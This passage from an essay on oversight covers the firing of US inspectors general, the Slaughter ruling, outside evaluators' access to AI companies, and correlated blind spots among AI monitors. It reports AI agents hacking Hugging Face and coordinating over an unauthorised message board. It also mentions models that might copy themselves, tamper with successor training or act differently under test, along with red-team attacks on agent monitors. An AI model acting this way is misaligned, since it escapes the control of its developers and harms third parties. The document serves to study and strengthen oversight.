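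### The removal of the watchdogs

In the basic model, safeguards are fixed by the time the new executive takes office, although Peterson notes that an autocrat who weakened them would increase the danger. A new US president showed in January 2025 how quickly some safeguards can change.

Inspectors general work inside federal agencies, investigating waste, fraud and misconduct. On 24 January, his fifth day in office, President Trump fired 17 of them, including those at all but two cabinet agencies. Each received the same two-sentence email about "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. Their agencies then cut off their access to computers and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

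A president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. Congress tightened the law in 2022 to require reasons specific to each case, in response to firings by Trump in 2020 (The Washington Times, 2025). Eight fired inspectors general sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the president had broken the law (Government Executive, 2025). But she refused to reinstate them. Reinstatement required showing irreparable harm, and she pointed out that the president could give proper notice and remove them again 30 days later. The Senate had also confirmed some of their successors by then, according to FedManager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General*.

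The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews whether US counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties, and has reported on Section 702 and the mass collection of phone records. On 21 January 2025, the White House emailed two of its members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days, and fired them when they did not (JURIST, *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired*, 2025). The president removed all three of the Board's Democrats, leaving only one member (Hendrix, *Watching the Watchers*, 2025). The Board needs three members for a quorum (EPIC, 2025), and without a quorum it cannot open investigations or issue reports (Center for Democracy & Technology).

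LeBlanc and Felten also sued. Board members serve six-year terms, but the law does not expressly stop a president from removing them early. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that removing members at will would conflict with the Board's design as a nonpartisan body of experts, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). He ordered both members reinstated. The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his order in July. In October it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

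### Trump v. Slaughter

Rebecca Slaughter was a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The law allowed a president to remove her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump fired her without citing any of these grounds, and she sued. A district court ordered that she could return to work, but the Supreme Court suspended the order while it considered the case (Mayer Brown (2026)).

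Slaughter relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that let Congress protect members of some independent agencies from removal. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled it 6–3. The Court held that Congress cannot restrict the president's power to remove the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, according to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who therefore "may remove his subordinates at will" (HR Law Watch's *Supreme Court Affirms Presidential Power to Fire Executive Agency Officials at Will* (2026)). He also relied on the First Congress's 1789 discussion of the question, in which James Madison and others endorsed the president's power to remove executive officers (Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Slaughter*). In *Humphrey's Executor*, the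 Court had avoided this conclusion by holding that an FTC commissioner exercised no part of the executive power.

The democratic argument for the ruling is that voters choose the president and can hold him responsible for an agency only if he controls the people who run it. The power to remove officials would also let a democratic successor replace loyalists whom an autocrat had put in the watchdogs, which strong protection from removal would prevent. But the same power lets a president remove the people who investigate his own government, and voters can't punish abuses that nobody has uncovered. Better appointment rules could reduce this danger, but they cannot keep an official in office once the president is free to dismiss her.

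Roberts left exceptions for offices that do not carry executive power, such as the courts and the Federal Reserve (Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026)). In a separate, narrow ruling on a Federal Reserve official whom Trump had fired for cause, the Court found that the administration had not given her a proper chance to argue her case (National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

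The decision also affects officials like Tom. Federal workers who think they lost their jobs unfairly can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reports that the day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of a board member the president had fired. In March the board had accepted that the attorney general can fire immigration judges and other "inferior officers" without restriction. Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026) reports that the full Federal Circuit has agreed to review that decision. For now, an official fired for refusing an order may have to appeal to board members whom the president can also fire.

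### What the watchdogs can still do

The FTC keeps its legal powers over companies, including the power to act against firms that mishandle personal data, but its commissioners now use them knowing that the president can fire them for any reason.

Inspectors general can still audit their agencies and investigate misconduct. The law requiring notice and reasons for a removal remains in force. *Slaughter* did not directly decide whether that law is valid, since the law delays a removal without limiting the grounds for it. But under Judge Reyes's decision, an inspector general removed illegally may get no more than back pay. She left the question of back pay open until after *Slaughter*, and in July 2026 told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

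The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has lost more. LeBlanc and Felten remained off the Board while the appeal continued, and on 13 November 2026 *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still urging the court to rule for them. The judges must decide whether Congress restricted the removal of members and, if so, whether *Slaughter* invalidates the restriction. The Board investigates and reports but cannot punish anyone, so its defenders can argue that it holds no executive power. Roberts's two examples suggest that the exception for such bodies is narrow.

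Even a win in court might do little to restore the Board. LeBlanc's term runs until 2028, but Felten could have stayed no later than 29 January 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). That date passed five months before the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. The removals left the Board with one member, so LeBlanc's return alone would not give it a quorum.

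Other courts are still working out how far the president's power extends. In the week after James wrote, a D.C. Circuit panel considered the removal of members of two little-known government boards (Birle, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, 2026). A federal judge in Puerto Rico has permanently blocked the removal of three members of the board that oversees the island's finances (Democracy Defenders Fund, *Federal Judge Permanently Blocks Trump’s Unlawful Federal Oversight and Management Board Firings*, 2026). That board covers only one territory, so the ruling is a weak guide to what will happen to national watchdogs.

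In Peterson's terms, firing the inspectors general was open abuse of a rule, the kind of abuse that codification is supposed to deter. The breach was public from the start, and a judge confirmed it eight months later, but the inspectors general did not get their jobs back. Records deter officials only if someone can reverse the abuses they reveal. In the worked example, b measures that deterrence. If b were 1 instead of 4, the turning point would fall from 0.23 to zero, and any increase in codification would raise the total risk.

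## The few organisations that evaluate AI companies

Only a few outside organisations, known as evaluators, test AI companies' models or review their safety practices. A company can send its evaluators away, much as a US president can dismiss the officials who investigate his government. The best-known evaluator is METR, an American nonprofit that became independent in 2023 and has examined both Anthropic and OpenAI.

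### What evaluators do

AI companies make claims about the safety of their own models, and evaluators check those claims. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the purpose of outside assessments as confirming such claims or adding evidence to them.

METR says it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. It also runs test attacks on the systems that companies use to monitor their AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system, and a later three-week exercise with Redwood Research, a safety organisation, tested OpenAI's. Both exercises found new weaknesses.

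An evaluator therefore has some access, does its own analysis and reaches a judgement, but cannot impose consequences. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use, it could tell the company and perhaps the public. The company could ignore that finding, whereas Anna needs a tribunal to overturn a finding against her.

### Why testing a finished model is not enough

Until recently, evaluators often got access to a model only shortly before its public release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, gives three reasons why that is too late.

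A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. During that time, a badly behaved model could set up unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with the training of its successor. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs and how staff respond to a warning. An evaluator who only tests the model cannot assess these procedures. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, but an evaluator who can read records of their ordinary work can compare it with their behaviour in the test.

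In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Apollo points out that the incident arose long before evaluators usually test a model. This argument favoured Apollo's own plans, since it was then preparing to become an embedded evaluator, one whose staff have continuing access inside a company, but testing a finished model cannot prevent an attack during its development.

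### What the companies promised

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei comparing them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September.

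Signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence made a weaker pledge than Altman's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company can do that while showing them much less than an employee sees. OpenAI presents its new programme as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this may well be true but notes that the company did not mention Altman's pledge.

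### The agreements compared

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a six-person team from METR. The team uses Anthropic's internal tools, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the team's equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, but it can require redactions.

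Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish. METR itself has worked on weaker terms. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it made no redactions.

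OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares three of OpenAI's agreements and the one between Anthropic and METR.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
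| What does it see? | Internal tools, unpublished data, staff interviews | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; some staff | Saved models and records from one large training run | A handful of models and their raw reasoning; selected safety tests |
| Who pays? | METR takes no payment; Anthropic supplies AI use and workspace | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | METR takes no money from AI companies | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing and workspace |
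| Who can redact or delay? | Anthropic can redact | OpenAI can redact and request delays | OpenAI can redact and request delays | OpenAI can redact and request delays |
| Who can end the access? | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |

The last row follows from both programmes being voluntary. OpenAI's arrangements are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team will study whether training rewards a model for undermining its developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice a model planning to do so.

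METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR may set its own priorities within that run.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks of embedded access to OpenAI from early December. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more and will publish what OpenAI granted or refused. But it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although risks from internal use are one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives those findings in the full, unredacted report. The committee can question OpenAI's executives, but the public has to trust it to do so.

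Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, has a different role because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. This work may make models safer, but its main purpose is to help OpenAI, and the public learns only what Goodfire publishes.

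### Talking to employees

Evaluators often need employees to tell them where to look. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Apollo can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Suppose Maya, an engineer who is not on the list, notices that a monitoring system has been off for a week and approaches one of Apollo's evaluators. The evaluator must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with her, so the company would probably learn that she had come forward. Apollo can publish what she tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo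 may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

In response, OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. A company also has good reasons to control who discusses its secrets with outsiders, but these rules weaken "fire alarm" oversight.

OpenAI's staff had a recent reason to be careful, because the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, OpenAI said the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

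Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny acting improperly or leaking to the press. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, they say they dealt with outside parties only as their jobs required. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules during the investigation, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni was working on safety commitments between companies, with what he understood to be senior support, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident, because the IT department had not removed access she no longer needed, and reported it within minutes.

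Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Either way, employees have learned that contact with an evaluator may become an issue in a dismissal, and the letter asks OpenAI to state clearly what employees may do. The letter also expresses concern that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, but on narrower terms than Altman had promised. Nobody has shown that the firings were the reason for the narrower terms.

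*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) argues that the episode shows AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) concludes more broadly that self-policing is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so has a stake in the question.

### Findings without the evidence

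METR had much wider access at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help its competitors.

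That reason is plausible, and METR listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that some evidence is missing, but they cannot check whether it supports the conclusion. METR said that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

METR has also publicly disagreed with a company that gave it access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This is moderately good evidence of independence. It would be better evidence if METR had told Anthropic that a profitable model was unsafe and had kept its access afterwards, but its published reviews don't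 yet include such a case.

### What an evaluation costs

Skilled labour is one of the main costs of evaluating AI companies. According to METR, two of its employees and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days for the Hugging Face investigation, or at most 18 person-days on site. They focused on one week in July.

The assessment at Anthropic took much longer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, and included about fifteen interviews. Repeating it four times a year at five companies would take 550 person-weeks, the work of roughly 12 full-time specialists. If each specialist cost $500,000 a year, including computing and support, answering only one question about each company would cost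 $6 million a year. Apollo's four months at OpenAI will take 24 person-months if its six staff work there full time.

METR can afford work on this scale. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A new evaluator would struggle to raise that much, because it needs experienced staff and secure computers before a company will give it access, and it has little to show donors until it gets that access.

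Computing can be expensive too. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR access key and ran up a $600,000 bill on public AI models, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. METR lost no money because the developer had given it free credits. An evaluator without free credits would have to pay for its testing or do less of it.

The theft also shows why companies may want few evaluators. A METR researcher had left a program containing the key open to the internet, and a flaw had silently switched off the program's login check. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through another system that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that neither incident revealed sensitive information, and it has since spent more on security.

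METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects companies, but it also prevents most of METR's staff from checking their colleagues' work on the most sensitive models.

### An evaluator too weak to matter

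In September, before Anthropic had published its terms, Gyges argued that METR could not meaningfully check the company because METR had too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave them. METR admits that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks the accountants' rules would probably require METR to withdraw from examining Anthropic.

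Gyges thinks the comparison with bank supervisors makes matters worse, because METR cannot check Anthropic the way a government regulator can check a bank. To Gyges, the comparison even looks suspiciously like an attempt to evade real oversight. Whatever Anthropic intended, a weak evaluator could do harm if legislators took its presence as proof of effective oversight.

METR has some good replies to these concerns. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, apart from free use of their models, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It publishes its findings and states when a company has redacted them. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explains that METR had not meant to claim it audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. In his bank comparison, Amodei therefore gave METR a larger role than it had claimed in that post.

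The social ties exist partly because few people understand these models well. Of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute. Rules as strict as those for accountants would exclude many people with careers like theirs, and companies might find it easier to mislead the evaluators who remained. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

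These replies answer the charge that companies buy METR's opinions. They are less effective against concerns about friendships, and they don't address a company's power to end access. Rules could reduce both problems without excluding most experts. For example, evaluators could bar anyone with a close friend or partner at a company from assessing it, and a contract could guarantee access for a fixed term whatever the findings.

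### An evaluator too important to check

An evaluator can also become so important that nobody is willing or able to challenge it. METR examines two leading rival AI companies and has a contract to advise the European AI Office, the EU body that supervises the most capable models. If METR made the same mistake at both companies, regulators who relied on its advice might repeat it. Anyone correcting it would need the evidence that the companies had redacted, and few people outside METR could interpret that evidence.

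The large accounting firms have faced both dangers. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work there. These fees gave it a strong reason to keep Enron happy, and it approved accounts that hid the company's true condition. Enron went bankrupt in 2001. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice, a verdict the Supreme Court later overturned. Its collapse reduced the number of giant accounting firms from five to four.

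Three years later, one of the four, KPMG, admitted helping wealthy clients evade taxes. US prosecutors agreed to defer its prosecution in return for $456 million and a set of reforms. The attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, explained that convicting an organisation can harm innocent workers and even the national economy. With so few firms left, large companies would also have struggled to replace KPMG.

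Unlike Andersen, METR takes no fees from the companies it examines. But it depends on them for access, so it could still feel pressure to stay on good terms. Competition would not necessarily help, because companies could shop for a lenient evaluator. After Enron, Congress stopped auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit and created a public board to inspect the auditors' work. METR's work at Anthropic rests on an agreement between the two organisations, and no equivalent board inspects it, although states could one day license and inspect AI auditors.

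A less ambitious step would be to let a second evaluator see the unredacted evidence behind the first one's most important conclusions. Reviewing evidence takes less labour than collecting it, and a company that already trusts several evaluators with secrets would take only a small additional risk. The second evaluator would need different staff and, ideally, different tools. METR analysed data mostly with AI that Anthropic supplied for free, and two evaluators who relied on the same model might miss the same problems.

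## Why several monitors can fail together

Government watchdogs that use the same AI model may all overlook the same abuse. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several supposedly separate checks at once.

Suppose a country appoints three bodies to look for abuse in its security agency's search logs: an inspector general, a parliamentary committee and a court. Each has its own staff and contractor, but all three contractors built their software on the same model. An officer looks up his former wife and enters the number of a real investigation as his reason. If the model classifies any search with a valid case number as routine, all three bodies will clear the search, and together they protect against this kind of abuse no better than one would alone.

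Monitoring bodies can end up using the same model without any plan, because each has good reason to choose the most accurate one it can find. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with showing in 2021 that a shared scoring tool can look best to each institution and still leave society worse off, because the failures coincide. Researchers call the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type "algorithmic monoculture".

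### The joint miss rate

If k monitors each miss a violation with probability p, and their misses are independent, they all miss it with probability p^k. For three monitors that each miss 10% of violations, that is 0.1%. Now suppose a shared fault governs a fraction c of cases, and in those cases the monitors either all catch the violation or all miss it. The joint miss rate is then:

c·p + (1 − c)·p^k

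| Share of cases under a shared fault (c) | All of 3 monitors miss | All of 10 monitors miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1 | 1.09% | 1.00% |
| 0.3 | 3.07% | 3.00% |
| 0.5 | 5.05% | 5.00% |
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |

Even a shared fault that affects one case in ten makes the joint miss rate about 11 times higher. Adding seven more monitors then hardly helps, because the rate cannot fall below c·p.

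The formula assumes that one alarm is enough to start an investigation. If two of the three monitors must raise an alarm, they miss 2.8% of violations even when c is 0. But acting on every alarm means investigating more innocent people. If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of innocent people, three independent monitors will together flag almost 3%.

### Experiments on shared mistakes

Monitors can avoid the worst case by using different models, but models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models and a harder set of questions,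 the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures the similarity of two models as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would choose the same option. A score of 0 means that the two models agree only as often as they would by chance, and the maximum score is 1.

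Nine models then marked written answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller model made by the judge's own developer, but 67% from a more accurate model made by another company. This is a reason for caution when an evaluator uses a company's own model to help examine that company, as METR did at Anthropic.

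Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from different developers and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and did not prove that similarity caused the generous marking.

Studies from 2026 found the same problem in newer models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes the panel was worth:

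k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02%. The models in each of the three most similar pairs came from different companies.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. In a smaller test with 130 multiple-choice science questions, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. But when the models had to write their own answers to 79 of these questions, they all failed the same ten. Looking for abuse is often more like the written test, because investigators don't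 have a short list that includes the right answer.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) ran the experiment closest to monitoring in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They tested how often two models both accepted a false claim, using 15 publicly downloadable models. They got each verdict from a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share was slightly higher for mixed pairs. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest depended on how often each model was wrong.

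In the joint miss formula, c is the correlation between any two monitors' misses. If c is between 0.26 and 0.39, three monitors that each miss 10% of violations would all miss the same 2.7% to 4.0% of violations, roughly 27 to 40 times the 0.1% expected if they failed independently. These estimates are rough because the correlations come from test questions, and Chen proves that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often three or more fail together.

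### Similar models or hard questions?

Two AI models can fail many of the same questions because those questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Once they allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the unexplained similarity disappeared, and some pairs of models looked slightly less alike than expected by chance.

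However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, this method will treat the questions they all get wrong as hard. OpenAI's models looked unrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, but similar when they added other companies' models. Kohli avoided this problem by measuring difficulty by how much people disagreed. On that measure, difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

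The remedy for violations that every monitor misses depends on why they miss them. If models share mistakes because their developers trained them in similar ways, adding a model trained differently might help. If some cases are hard for any model, monitoring needs people or another kind of evidence.

Shared mistakes can also harm innocent people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each employer had picked interviewees at random. Some of the excluded applicants were probably weak candidates whom every employer should reject, so the simulation does not show how many rejections were mistakes. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture makes such exclusion more likely and conclude that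 it is less harmful than critics suppose. Their argument concerns decisions such as hiring and lending, while an appeal exists to catch an earlier mistake. If Anna's tribunal relies on the same model as the agency that suspended her, it may repeat the agency's mistake.

### What a supplier can do

A shared supplier can also withdraw, restrict or change the model that several monitors need. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company said it would disable them for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The government lifted the restrictions around 1 July (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*). Parts of the National Security Agency also lost access to Mythos 5 in June, amid Anthropic's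 dispute with the Pentagon (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

The government gave cybersecurity as its reason for the controls, and nothing suggests that it was trying to weaken a watchdog. But the episode shows that an order to one company can affect everyone who relies on it. If all of a government's watchdogs used the same supplier, it might be able to disable them without dismissing anyone.

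AI vendors' restrictions are a problem mainly for small customers. When Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance, the Pentagon could test models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). A watchdog with one contract and a small technical staff might have to stop work for months.

Changes to a model are harder to notice. Suppose an update makes the model more likely to accept case numbers, and each monitor's miss rate rises from 10% to 30%. The software keeps working but raises fewer flags, which a director could easily mistake for better behaviour by the agency.

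### Using different suppliers

If three watchdogs each use a different supplier, two can keep working when one supplier withdraws its model. This is a strong reason to use different suppliers, even if their models share many blind spots.

The loss of accuracy depends on how the watchdogs combine their verdicts. Chen tried 455 combinations of three models and found that a majority vote was on average 2 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three on easier questions, and 10 points less accurate on harder ones, because weaker models outvoted the strongest. When the models were about equally good, a varied group beat repeated answers from the best single model by about 2.7 points. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.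 Watchdogs should therefore investigate any serious objection rather than take a vote, and accept the extra false alarms.

Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut the share of violations missed by all three monitors from 3.7% to 2.7%, if each monitor still missed 10%. The benefit would disappear if using weaker models raised each monitor's miss rate to a little over 13%. Running three similarly priced models also costs about three times as much as running one.

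Using models from different companies does not guarantee different mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

### Publicly run models

A government or university could run a model on its own computers for watchdogs to use. No company could then withdraw or alter that copy, and the operator could test each new version before using it. Starting from a model whose files are public would avoid the cost of training one, but the operator would inherit that model's blind spots. The operator would still pay for computers, security and specialists, and its model might fall behind the best commercial ones.

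If a monitoring service cost $10 million a year, 20 watchdogs could share it for $500,000 each, but this would concentrate control again because they would all depend on one model and one operator. If a ministry ran both a security agency and the model used by the agency's watchdogs, it would have all the power of a private supplier and a stronger motive to misuse it. Watchdogs are similarly vulnerable if their heads all owe their jobs to one minister, whatever software they use.

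### Measuring independence

You can test whether monitors fail together by planting violations and counting how many get past all of them. If 5% of violations get past every monitor, 100 planted cases have a 99% chance of revealing at least one. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases, each caught by at least one monitor. If a realistic case costs $200 to write, the smaller test costs $20,000 and the larger one $600,000. Running the models costs much less. Chen's reported experiments cost only about $270, mostly because software could mark the answers.

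Another test for shared errors needs no answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". One claim must be false, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. But the test misses a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well a compression program could shorten their answers together, since answers with similar structure compress better. They used these comparisons to choose varied panels of five models, which gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable panels. The improvement was small, and Tieman and Markou think this is partly because current models differ so little.

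*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI models that write and test software, recommends measuring independence again whenever a model changes, because the old measurement may no longer hold.

### Human checks and other methods

People can detect a shared fault by reviewing a random sample of the cases that every monitor has cleared. Suppose officers make a million searches a year and 10,000 are abusive. With a joint miss rate of 5%, all three monitors would miss about 500 of these, and a random sample of 10,000 cleared searches would contain about five. At ten minutes per search and $60 an hour, the review would cost about $100,000. It would find only 1% of the missed abuses, but that would be enough to reveal the shared fault, because independent monitors would have missed only ten in the whole year and the sample would probably contain none of them.

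Reviewers could find more shared mistakes by concentrating on suspicious cases. Gorbett and colleagues trained software to pick out claims that two models had probably both accepted by mistake. Between 31% and 48% of the top tenth of its picks were false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. The software did much worse on unfamiliar material, so reviewers should still choose some of the sample at random.

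People's mistakes seem to overlap less than models' do. Kohli estimated that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models were. The comparison favours people, because an error that most people shared counted as the right answer. Reviewers should decide before they see the software's verdict, because otherwise they may repeat it.

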